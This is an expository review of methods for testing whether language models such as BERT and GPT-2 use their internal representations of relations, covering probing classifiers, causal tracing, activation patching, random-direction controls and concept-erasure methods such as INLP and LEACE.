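# Testing What a Language Model Knows About a Relation: Targeted and Non-Targeted Interventions on Its Representations

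## Relations, probes and interventions: what is being tested

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanks, and researchers often test it the same way. For "A laser is a ____ which creates coherent light", the right answer is "device". A model could reach this answer in two ways. It may represent the fact that a laser is a kind of device (linguists call this link between a thing and its category hypernymy) and use that fact to fill the blank. Or "laser", "light" and "device" may occur together so often in the training text that "device" scores well whether or not the model represents any categories at all. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) use this example in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They are particularly concerned that a model could get the right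 answer by favouring words that tend to occur near "light".

A language model can give the same answer whether or not it uses the relation being tested. To find out whether it does, researchers look for a representation of the relation in the model's internal states, alter it while the model runs, and see which answers change. The main difficulty is altering that representation without changing anything else.

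### Facts as sentences with a blank

The laser prompt comes from LAMA, a test set that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). In LAMA, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A cloze prompt is a sentence that states the fact with a blank in place of the object. Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank correctly, which defines knowledge by the model's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it.

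The test sentences for everyday facts were taken from existing text. Each was chosen because it contained both the subject and the object of a triple from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations such as "is a", "part of" and "used for". The object was then blanked out. The clause about coherent light was therefore already in the sentence, rather than written to test categories, and it gives the model extra clues.

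There is behavioural evidence that models rely on clues like this. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two altered versions of LAMA, one with negations inserted and one with a misleading word and a question mark ("Talk?") at the start of the prompt. A person who knew the fact would ignore the misleading word. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy drops steeply under this kind of change and that BERT can sometimes guess answers from shallow lexical cues.

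As Davies and colleagues point out, the original question is still open. Fragile answers show that surface cues affect the output, but they don't rule out that a representation of hypernymy contributes too. Shortening the prompt to "A laser is a type of ____" removes "light", but "laser" and "device" still occur together in text, so better prompts remove only some of the surface cues.

### Readable information and used information

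BERT processes a sentence in layers. Each layer produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or a piece of a word), using the vectors from the layer below. In the smaller standard version of BERT, a hidden state has 768 numbers. The final layer's hidden state at the blank determines which word the model puts there.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. The researcher runs the model on labelled sentences, stores the hidden states *h*, and trains the probe to predict the label *z* from *h*, without changing the model. If the probe does well on new sentences, *h* carries information about *z*. But the probe and the model learn separately, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses at length. A successful probe therefore shows a correlation between *h* and *z*, but the model may never use *z* for its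 own predictions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three ways probing can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may not use what the probe detects, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. The first is a serious risk for a hypernymy probe, which could score well just by learning which words occur together.

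Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe nonetheless recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same architecture started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy was about 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

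In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on word prediction. A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe reached 92% accuracy. Deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Both properties were easy for a probe to read, but BERT seemed to use only part of speech at that point in the model.

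These figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, as in a cloze prompt, deleting information about phrase starts did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after deleting random directions. Another possibility, suggested by Elazar and colleagues, is that BERT uses phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer uses them by the final one.

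The same gap appears in a newer model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024. They used a separate network to split the model's hidden states into features, which are directions that ideally stand for one concept each. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Switching off features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were switched off. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. On held-out statements the difference was smaller, 12% against 8.5%. The high figures are partly expected, because the researchers chose those features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative, because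 it shows that alignment with the probe was a poor guide to influence.

Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that a model leaves the information unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer states changed the count even though probes recovered little count information from them. Probes are still useful for shortlisting places in a model to try an intervention, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes as common practice.

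### Aim and scope

In an intervention, the researcher runs the model up to some layer, replaces the hidden state *h* with an altered version, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new predictions with the old ones. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses the example "the boy with the keys ____ the door". The subject is singular, so the correct verb is "locks". Suppose someone edits the hidden state at the blank so that it encodes a plural subject, and BERT switches to "lock". If the edit changed nothing else, BERT must have been using grammatical number to choose the verb.

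Canby and colleagues write this edit as do(*Z* = plural), where *Z* is the property, and write do(*Z* = 0) for an edit that removes number without replacing it. A *targeted* intervention sets the property to a chosen value, while a *non-targeted* one only damages or removes what is there. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) draws a similar distinction between modifying the encoded information and removing it. Targeted interventions allow a more specific prediction, that the answer should become "lock", whereas after a non-targeted intervention it should only become less reliable.

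An intervention's scope is a separate choice from whether it is targeted, and all four combinations exist. A narrow intervention uses a probe for one relation or property and is meant to change only what that probe reads. A broad intervention changes the hidden state without regard to which relations the changed part carries. Researchers often conflate the two choices, probably because "targeted" sounds like "precise".

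| | Guided by one probe | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Edit the state at the verb until a number probe reads "plural" | Replace the whole hidden state for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" |
| **Non-targeted** | Push the state so that a hypernymy probe stops detecting hypernymy | Delete randomly chosen directions |

The Paris and Tokyo swap is the easiest to misjudge. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity at a time, includes this full replacement as a baseline. The swap has a definite aim, which is to make a model completing "Paris is in the country of" answer "Japan". But the same vector also carries Tokyo's language, time zone and longitude, so a correct "Japan" gives no reason to think that the model represents the country separately from these other attributes.

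The attack on a hypernymy probe does the reverse, using a probe but no target value. In their experiments on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, Davies and colleagues nudged hidden states in whatever direction raised the probe's error. Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions for comparison, using neither a probe nor a target value, to measure how much harm comes from disturbing the state at all.

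Papers also use "targeted" to describe the property under study. The abstract of *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* describes "targeted causal interventions" that damage representations, meaning that they attack a chosen property. The related-work section classifies the same attacks as untargeted because they name no new value for that property. Canby and colleagues likewise use "non-targeted properties" for all the properties an intervention should leave alone. It is safer to reserve "targeted" for interventions that name a new value, and to call the relation an experiment studies the "relation under test".

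### Why relations are harder than grammatical number

Grammatical number is much easier to experiment on than a relation. Number belongs to one word, it has two values in English, and the verb form shows the result of the experiment.

A relation such as hypernymy holds between two items, like "laser" and "device", and is not a property of either one alone. Davies and colleagues therefore give their probe two hidden states, one from the blank and one from a candidate answer, and train it to judge whether the relation holds between them. The relevant information may also be spread over the states of several words. They note that linear deletion methods like the one in *Amnesic Probing* cannot handle that case.

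A replacement value is also harder to choose for a relation than for grammatical number. The alternative to singular is plural, but "is a kind of" has no obvious opposite. For a yes-or-no probe, the only other value is "the relation does not hold", which doesn't determine what word BERT should predict. If an intervention removes hypernymy, BERT should stop predicting "device", but it's unclear whether it should predict "beam" or "tool" instead. The distinction between targeted and non-targeted interventions is also less clear with a two-way probe, because pushing its prediction away from "holds" is the same as pushing it towards "does not hold".

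Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the object of a fact, for instance by replacing France with Japan as the country Paris is in. This is a proper replacement with a predictable answer, but it tests something slightly different, because it changes only one fact that uses the relation "is located in" and leaves the relation itself unchanged.

Finally, relations are often connected. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country entails its continent, and that one can often predict the country from the time zone. Davies and colleagues make a similar point about common-sense relations, noting that a tree's leaves and bark hint at what kind of thing it is. Changing one relation should therefore have some side effects on others. If a model moved Paris to Japan but kept it in Europe, its answers would be inconsistent, yet the scoring in *RAVEL* rewards this result because it counts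 any change to the other attributes as a failure to isolate the country.

### What a good test has to show

An experiment supports the claim that a model uses its representation of a relation if answers about that relation change as predicted and answers about other relations stay the same. A change in the other answers is an off-relation effect. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that borrows the design of *RAVEL*, the model should place Paris in Japan after the intervention but still complete a sentence about the language of Paris with "French".

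A change in the answers means little without a check on other relations, since a model with badly scrambled hidden states will also stop outputting "device". If the intervention does affect another relation, it may have been imprecise, or the model may store the two relations inseparably. If no answers change, the model may not use the relation, or the intervention may have missed part of its representation or come after the layer where the model used it. Canby and colleagues distinguish some of these cases by measuring, in the edited state itself, how fully the target property changed (completeness) and how little other properties changed (selectivity).

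The off-relation check also applies to the laser example. A hypernymy probe may itself have learned word association. An attack on that probe would then damage association and remove "device" from the answers, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model knows hypernymy. But general information about which words occur near "laser" should also help the model complete "A laser is used for ____". If the attack leaves those answers intact while the "is a" answers fail, general word association becomes a much weaker explanation. It can't be ruled out, because the model could have memorised which words follow "a laser is a" specifically, and in that case it is hard to distinguish knowing a category from remembering a phrase.

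Since relations overlap, requiring an intervention on one relation to have no effect on others would often be too strict. Davies and colleagues propose a graded prediction instead. If one task depends on some of the same properties as a second task but shares none with a third, an intervention that damages the first should hurt the second more than the third. If the third suffers just as much, the intervention has probably missed the intended properties or damaged too many others, and the experiment cannot support a strong causal conclusion about the relation under test.

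## Broad perturbations: noise, corrupted inputs and random directions

Adding random numbers to a model's hidden states is the crudest way to intervene on it. This requires no trained probe, so the result can't depend on whether a probe picked up hypernymy or only word association. But the noise is untargeted, so it damages whatever information the state holds. Researchers mostly use it to look for where a model recalls a fact, or as a baseline for more precise edits.

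### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the best-known method of this kind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 works from left to right and predicts only the next word, so each prompt stops just before the object. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", the right continuation is "Seattle". The method runs each prompt three times:

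1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the subject, which are the vectors that enter the first layer for "Space Needle". They leave the other words alone.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with the saved clean one. The later layers then run as usual.

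If *P* is the probability of the correct object in the clean run, *P*\* its probability in the corrupted run, and *P*\*(*h*) its probability after restoring state *h*, then

total effect = *P* − *P*\*

indirect effect of *h* = *P*\*(*h*) − *P*\*

The researchers repeat the restored run for every token and layer, and average the effects over many prompts.

The noise is large. Its standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings themselves. When Meng and colleagues used much weaker noise, equal to one standard deviation, the total effect became so small that there was little left to restore. With the larger noise, the average probability of the correct object fell from 27.0% to 8.47% over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, brought back 8.7 points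 on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. (The paper's appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the gain only about 6.5 points.)

Each layer updates a token's hidden state in two ways. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's state separately. Restoring either contribution in a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored it in ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

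### Recall of the subject, whatever the relation

Adding noise to "Space Needle" damages everything the model could retrieve about the Space Needle, including its height, its architect and the fact that it is a tower. If the model then stops predicting "Seattle", the prediction evidently depends on identifying the subject of the prompt, but this result provides no specific evidence about how the model handles "is located in".

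Restoring a hidden state doesn't isolate what the model knows about one relation. In GPT-2, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so when a prompt opens with "The Space Needle", the state at the end of that name is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "was designed by". Restoring that state brings back all the information it holds about the subject, and later computation has to pick out the city. If the relation's words come before the subject, the state can reflect them, but tracing still restores that information together with everything else in the state.

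The laser example has the same problem. Knowledge of the category and word association both depend on the word "laser", so adding noise to it would damage both, and restoring the state would restore both.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested how much this matters by sorting GPT-2 XL's completions according to how the model had probably reached them. They counted an answer as exact recall if it was correct, concerned a well-known subject, stayed stable across paraphrases and showed no sign of a shortcut. For heuristics, they used invented people, so that the model couldn't have memorised anything about them, and kept confident answers that matched a known bias, such as guessing a country from the sound of a name. They counted answers that changed between paraphrases as guesswork.

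Only exact recall produced the clear mid-layer MLP peak at the end of the subject when traced on its own. A mixture of all three also produced it, even though two thirds of the mixture was heuristics and guesswork. Many tracing studies use the same 1,209 prompts. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 of them as likely to rely on heuristics and 365 as unlikely to be memorised. An averaged trace with the familiar peak is therefore weak evidence that the model recalled most of the facts in the sample. Individual traces are more informative: a small classifier given only the traces sorted prompts into four groups (the three above and ordinary non-factual text) with 72% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

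The location also varies between prompts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts open with the same three words, so their clean states over those words are identical. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the later words or from chance in the noise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found the pattern less stable across individual facts than Meng and colleagues had reported.

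The layers that matter most for recalling facts also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models and found that early attention layers mattered more than MLPs in those based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Putting corrupted values back into those attention layers barely reduced the effect, so they had to delete the layers' outputs altogether to confirm the finding.

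### Noise or another subject

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can replace "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome". Restoring a clean state in that run replaces the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower and should change the answer to "Paris". This makes the intervention targeted, though it is still broad.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise and replacement as ways of corrupting the input, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise reproduced the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues had found at around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. Restoring adjacent layers together also exaggerated the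 peak, making it 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

Noise does not always exaggerate, so one cannot simply discount its results. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. In a task about choosing a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer).

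Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise removes information and also disrupts the model's normal workings. They used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

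They then restored another group of heads, which normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Recovery was 1.04 after replacement and 0.49 after noise, where 1 means full recovery. They call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise damaged more than the information about which name was repeated, perhaps by creating states the model doesn't normally produce.

They recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists. For questions about relations, replacement also lets the researcher decide what varies, although it is hard to find two subjects that differ in exactly one relation. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country and age, but both are landmarks, so the category stays fixed. Hypernymy is harder to test this way, because replacing "laser" with "lamp" leaves "device" correct, while replacing it with "violin" changes the category along with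 nearly everything else.

Researchers still use both methods. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) described noise as little used by then, partly because a slightly lower noise level could leave the model able to complete the fact. But Choe and colleagues kept the original setting of three standard deviations, as did two studies from 2026. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rescales its effects because the damage from noise varies widely between models. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores the true answer against a false alternative and tests its chosen layers on facts not used to choose them. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that write formulas, uses replacement or average values instead of noise.

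### Random directions as a control

If an attack on a hypernymy probe makes the model stop predicting "device", any change of that size to the hidden state might have had the same effect. Researchers can check this by moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction. They can also delete random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, or switch off random neurons for the same reason.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran this check on steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a chat model's hidden states to change its behavior, for example to make it flatter users less. Across 109 settings in four models, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random directions had almost no effect, whether they had the same length as the steering vectors or were scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors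 did. Neither the length of the vectors nor the general disruption they caused could therefore explain the increase.

Random pushes aren't always harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered a measure of social content in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 at twice the strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drifted towards English under random pushes. For experiments that transplant a hidden state *h* from one run to another, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives a graded version of the control:

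*h̃* = ‖*h*‖ (*α* *ĥ* + √(1 − *α*²) *û*)

Here *ĥ* is the direction of *h*, *û* is a random direction perpendicular to it, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. Lowering *α* from 1 to 0 turns the transplanted state into a random one without changing its length. Among transplants that had originally worked, 20.7% still worked at *α* = 0. An edit should therefore be judged by how much its result exceeds the random one.

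Even so, a random direction is a weak baseline. In the 768 dimensions of a BERT hidden state, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04. A random push therefore barely moves the state along whatever direction encodes hypernymy, or along the directions for other relations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that random directions changed the model's predictions less than the difference between two real hidden states from unrelated text, when both had the same length. That difference is a tougher baseline because it points in a direction along which real states vary.

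Another option is to build the control from the same examples as the real edit, with the labels shuffled. The resulting direction can instead be too similar to the real one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that 25.3% of such directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Every shuffled direction with a larger effect than the real edit's average had a cosine above 0.8. A strong result from a shuffled control may therefore just mean that shuffling left much of the original direction in place.

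### Matching the size

"Equal size" can mean different things. Some attacks on probes limit the change in each coordinate, a convention from work on fooling image classifiers. Steering studies usually fix the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The table compares some changes to a hidden state of 768 numbers.

| Change | Largest change in any coordinate | Euclidean length |
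|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate moves by 0.1, up or down | 0.1 | 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.77 |
| Each coordinate moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 | about 0.1 | 0.1 × √(768/3) ≈ 1.60 |
| One coordinate moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One coordinate moves by 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

If an attack moves every coordinate by 0.1 and the control draws random amounts within the same limit, the two have the same largest change, but the control is 42% shorter and might do less damage just because of that. Matching only the length can also fail, because the control could then put the whole change into one coordinate. A simple fix is to make the control by shuffling the attack's coordinates and flipping their signs at random, which preserves both measures exactly.

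An edit of a given length can also be a large change in one model or layer and a small one in another, because hidden states differ in length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets the length of each edit to a fixed fraction *c* of the hidden state's length, so that *h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*d̂*, where *d̂* is the direction of the edit scaled to length 1.

### Edits for the wrong relation

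If a targeted edit has a larger effect than a random edit of the same size, the direction of the edit matters, but that direction may not represent the relation under test. For example, an attack on a hypernymy probe might damage everything the model encodes about "laser", while an equally large random edit would leave most of it intact.

A stricter control is to build a second edit of the same size, by the same method, for another relation, such as "is used for", and measure its effect on the "is a" answers. If "device" disappears under both edits, its disappearance doesn't show that the hypernymy edit acted specifically on hypernymy. With several relations, the results form a grid with one row per edit and one column per set of questions, and each edit should have its largest effect on the questions about its own relation. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) builds such a grid for nine concepts,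 including religion and money, and measures every effect relative to a random edit. The concepts that were easiest to steer also had the most specific effects.

The control can rule out edits that only appear successful. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the hidden state of a network that predicts how two objects move and collide. They required each edit to differ from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Edits to an object's velocity passed their specificity tests, but edits to its position failed.

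Comparing the directions of two edits cannot replace running them. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed another, and found that this change correlated only weakly (0.29) with the cosine between the two steering vectors. The cosine was of almost no use for predicting the size of the change.

Because relations overlap, the grid must allow an edit to one relation to have some effect on answers about another. The wrong-relation edit must also change the answers to its own questions. If an attack on "is used for" leaves the answers about use intact, it may have failed to remove "device" only because it was too weak.

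## Removing a property: projection methods and what they leave behind

Concept removal uses labelled examples to find the directions in the hidden state that encode one property, such as part of speech, and deletes them. It is a non-targeted intervention guided by a probe, so it can hide whether a word is a noun but can't make the hidden state represent that noun as a verb.

### Deleting what a classifier uses

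Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which later methods mostly try to improve on. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state *x* by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score *w* · *x* (plus a constant). The score depends only on how far *x* extends in the direction of *w*, so INLP deletes that part of *x*:

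*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x* / *w* · *w*) *w*

Every edited state then has *w* · *x*′ = 0. The vectors whose dot product with *w* is zero form the nullspace of *w*, and the step projects *x* onto it.

Suppose states have two coordinates and a classifier for grammatical number has the weights *w* = (3, 4). A singular noun with the state (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Since *w* · *w* = 25, INLP subtracts 10/25 of *w*, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A plural noun at (1, −2) scores −5 and ends up at (1.6, −1.2). Both now score zero, so this classifier can no longer separate them.

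The two states still differ. They lie on the same line through the origin, one at a distance of 1 and the other at 2. If plural nouns generally lie further out, a new classifier can separate them from singular nouns again. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected states, deletes its direction too, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. In two dimensions, the second round would delete everything. A BERT state has 768 dimensions, which allows more rounds, but if a property has many labels, each round can remove one direction per label.

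Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to try to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0% on the same vectors. INLP is designed only for linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

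### One direction instead of many

INLP often needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts a property is generally not the direction in which the groups' averages differ. Suppose two coordinates, centred on zero, have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and the averages for singular and plural nouns differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. A least-squares classifier will have weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels some irrelevant variation in the first. Deleting the direction (1, −1) changes the difference between the averages from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the next classifier can still use this difference to predict number.

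Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead removes the whole difference in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls this Mean Projection. On gendered word vectors, one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search directly for a small set of directions to delete. Their method, R-LACE, solves a minimax problem:

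min over *θ*, max over *P*, of Σ loss(*y*, *θ* · *Px*)

Here *y* is the label, *θ* is the classifier's weights, and *P* is a projection that deletes at most *k* directions. Training alternates between changing *θ* to lower the classifier's error and changing *P* to raise it. The set of such projections is hard to search because an average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE also allows the averages during the search. In BERT's states for short biographies, deleting one direction with R-LACE cut a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, while one round of INLP left it at 99.0%.

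In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a formula. They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. Equal averages are enough because replacing each state with its class average can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss, provided the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. If the averages are equal, all the replaced states are identical, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

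Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

In this formula, *μ* is the average state and *W* rescales the states so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* then picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example above, Mean Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to the value predicted from the second coordinate, which also makes the averages equal but gives a mean squared change of only 1.

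| Method | What it deletes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | The direction of each classifier in turn | Classifiers already trained become useless; a new one may still succeed if INLP stops too early |
| R-LACE | At most *k* directions, found by a search | An exact solution for linear regression; for classification, good results in practice but no proof |
| LEACE | Differences between class averages | No linear predictor beats a constant guess on the data used for fitting, and the mean squared change is as small as possible |

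*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new sentences. A probe that fails on the data used to fit LEACE confirms only that the formula worked, so researchers need to test removal on other examples.

### Amnesic probing and its two controls

For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six properties from BERT's final hidden states. For five of these properties, the table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words, as in a cloze prompt. A dependency label describes a word's grammatical link to another word, such as being its subject.

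| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase ends | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Named-entity type | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |
| Dependency label | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20.5% |

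For named entities and the 12-label version of part of speech, random deletion did little harm, so the choice of directions mattered. For dependency labels, random deletion did as much damage as the real edit. The count of 820 deleted directions is the number of rounds times the number of labels, and it exceeds the 768 dimensions of the state, so the two deletions could not be usefully compared. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7.1%, against 12.3% when they deleted the same number at random. They concluded that dependency information is important for word prediction, but random deletion caused most of the same fall.

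The other control was to attach a short vector standing for the correct label to each damaged state and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the deletion also removed something else, as it evidently did for dependency labels. This control is fairly lenient. The correct part of speech of a masked word is a hint that BERT doesn't normally get, which helps explain why accuracy rose above its original level. The retrained layer may also have learned to make up for other losses.

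Deleting a property affects some words much more than others. Deleting part of speech, as defined by 12 labels, cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The answers to category questions are nouns, such as "device", so the average effect across all words may be a poor guide to the effect on these answers.

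The removal method also affects which layers appear to use a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on unmasked words in each layer of BERT. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17, had little effect until layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Anyone using INLP alone would probably have misidentified the layers where BERT uses part of speech.

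### Grammatical number and a task that needs it

Predicting an arbitrary word in a sentence draws on many properties at once, so Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires the property they deleted, grammatical number. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ____ to the movies" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". They used INLP to delete number from the representation of either the subject ("boy") or the blank, one layer at a time.

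Deleting grammatical number from the subject lowered accuracy by 27 to 32 points in layers 0 to 5. The effect then shrank to 4 points at layer 8 and disappeared from layer 9 onward. Deleting it from the blank had almost no effect up to layer 8, then lowered accuracy by 9 points at layer 9 and 33 at layer 11. Deleting equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point in any layer after the input. The likely explanation is that information about number moves from the subject to the blank in the first eight layers, and that BERT no longer depends on the subject's copy afterwards.

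Much of the information about the subject's number evidently reached the blank indirectly, through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the blank from attending directly to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points.

They also applied the noun projections to the blank and the verb projections to the subject. Neither swap hurt accuracy much, so BERT seems to encode number differently for nouns and verbs. Like the wrong-relation edit, the swap also works as a control, since it deletes a real linguistic direction rather than a random one. The experiment is strong because its results fit together well, and they show that the damage depends on deleting the right direction from the right word at the right layer.

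### How a deleted property comes back

Removing a property may have no effect even when the model needs it. For example, deleting grammatical number at the blank in BERT's early layers is harmless, because later layers can recover it from the subject and the words between the subject and the blank.

Elazar and colleagues measured this kind of recovery by deleting part of speech in one layer and training new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, a deletion in any of the first seven layers left later probes 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy. Deletions in higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked, a deletion at layer 2 was much harder to undo, and no later probe exceeded 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common label. A visible word probably makes recovery easier because the state still encodes which word it is, and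 a word like "laser" is nearly always a noun.

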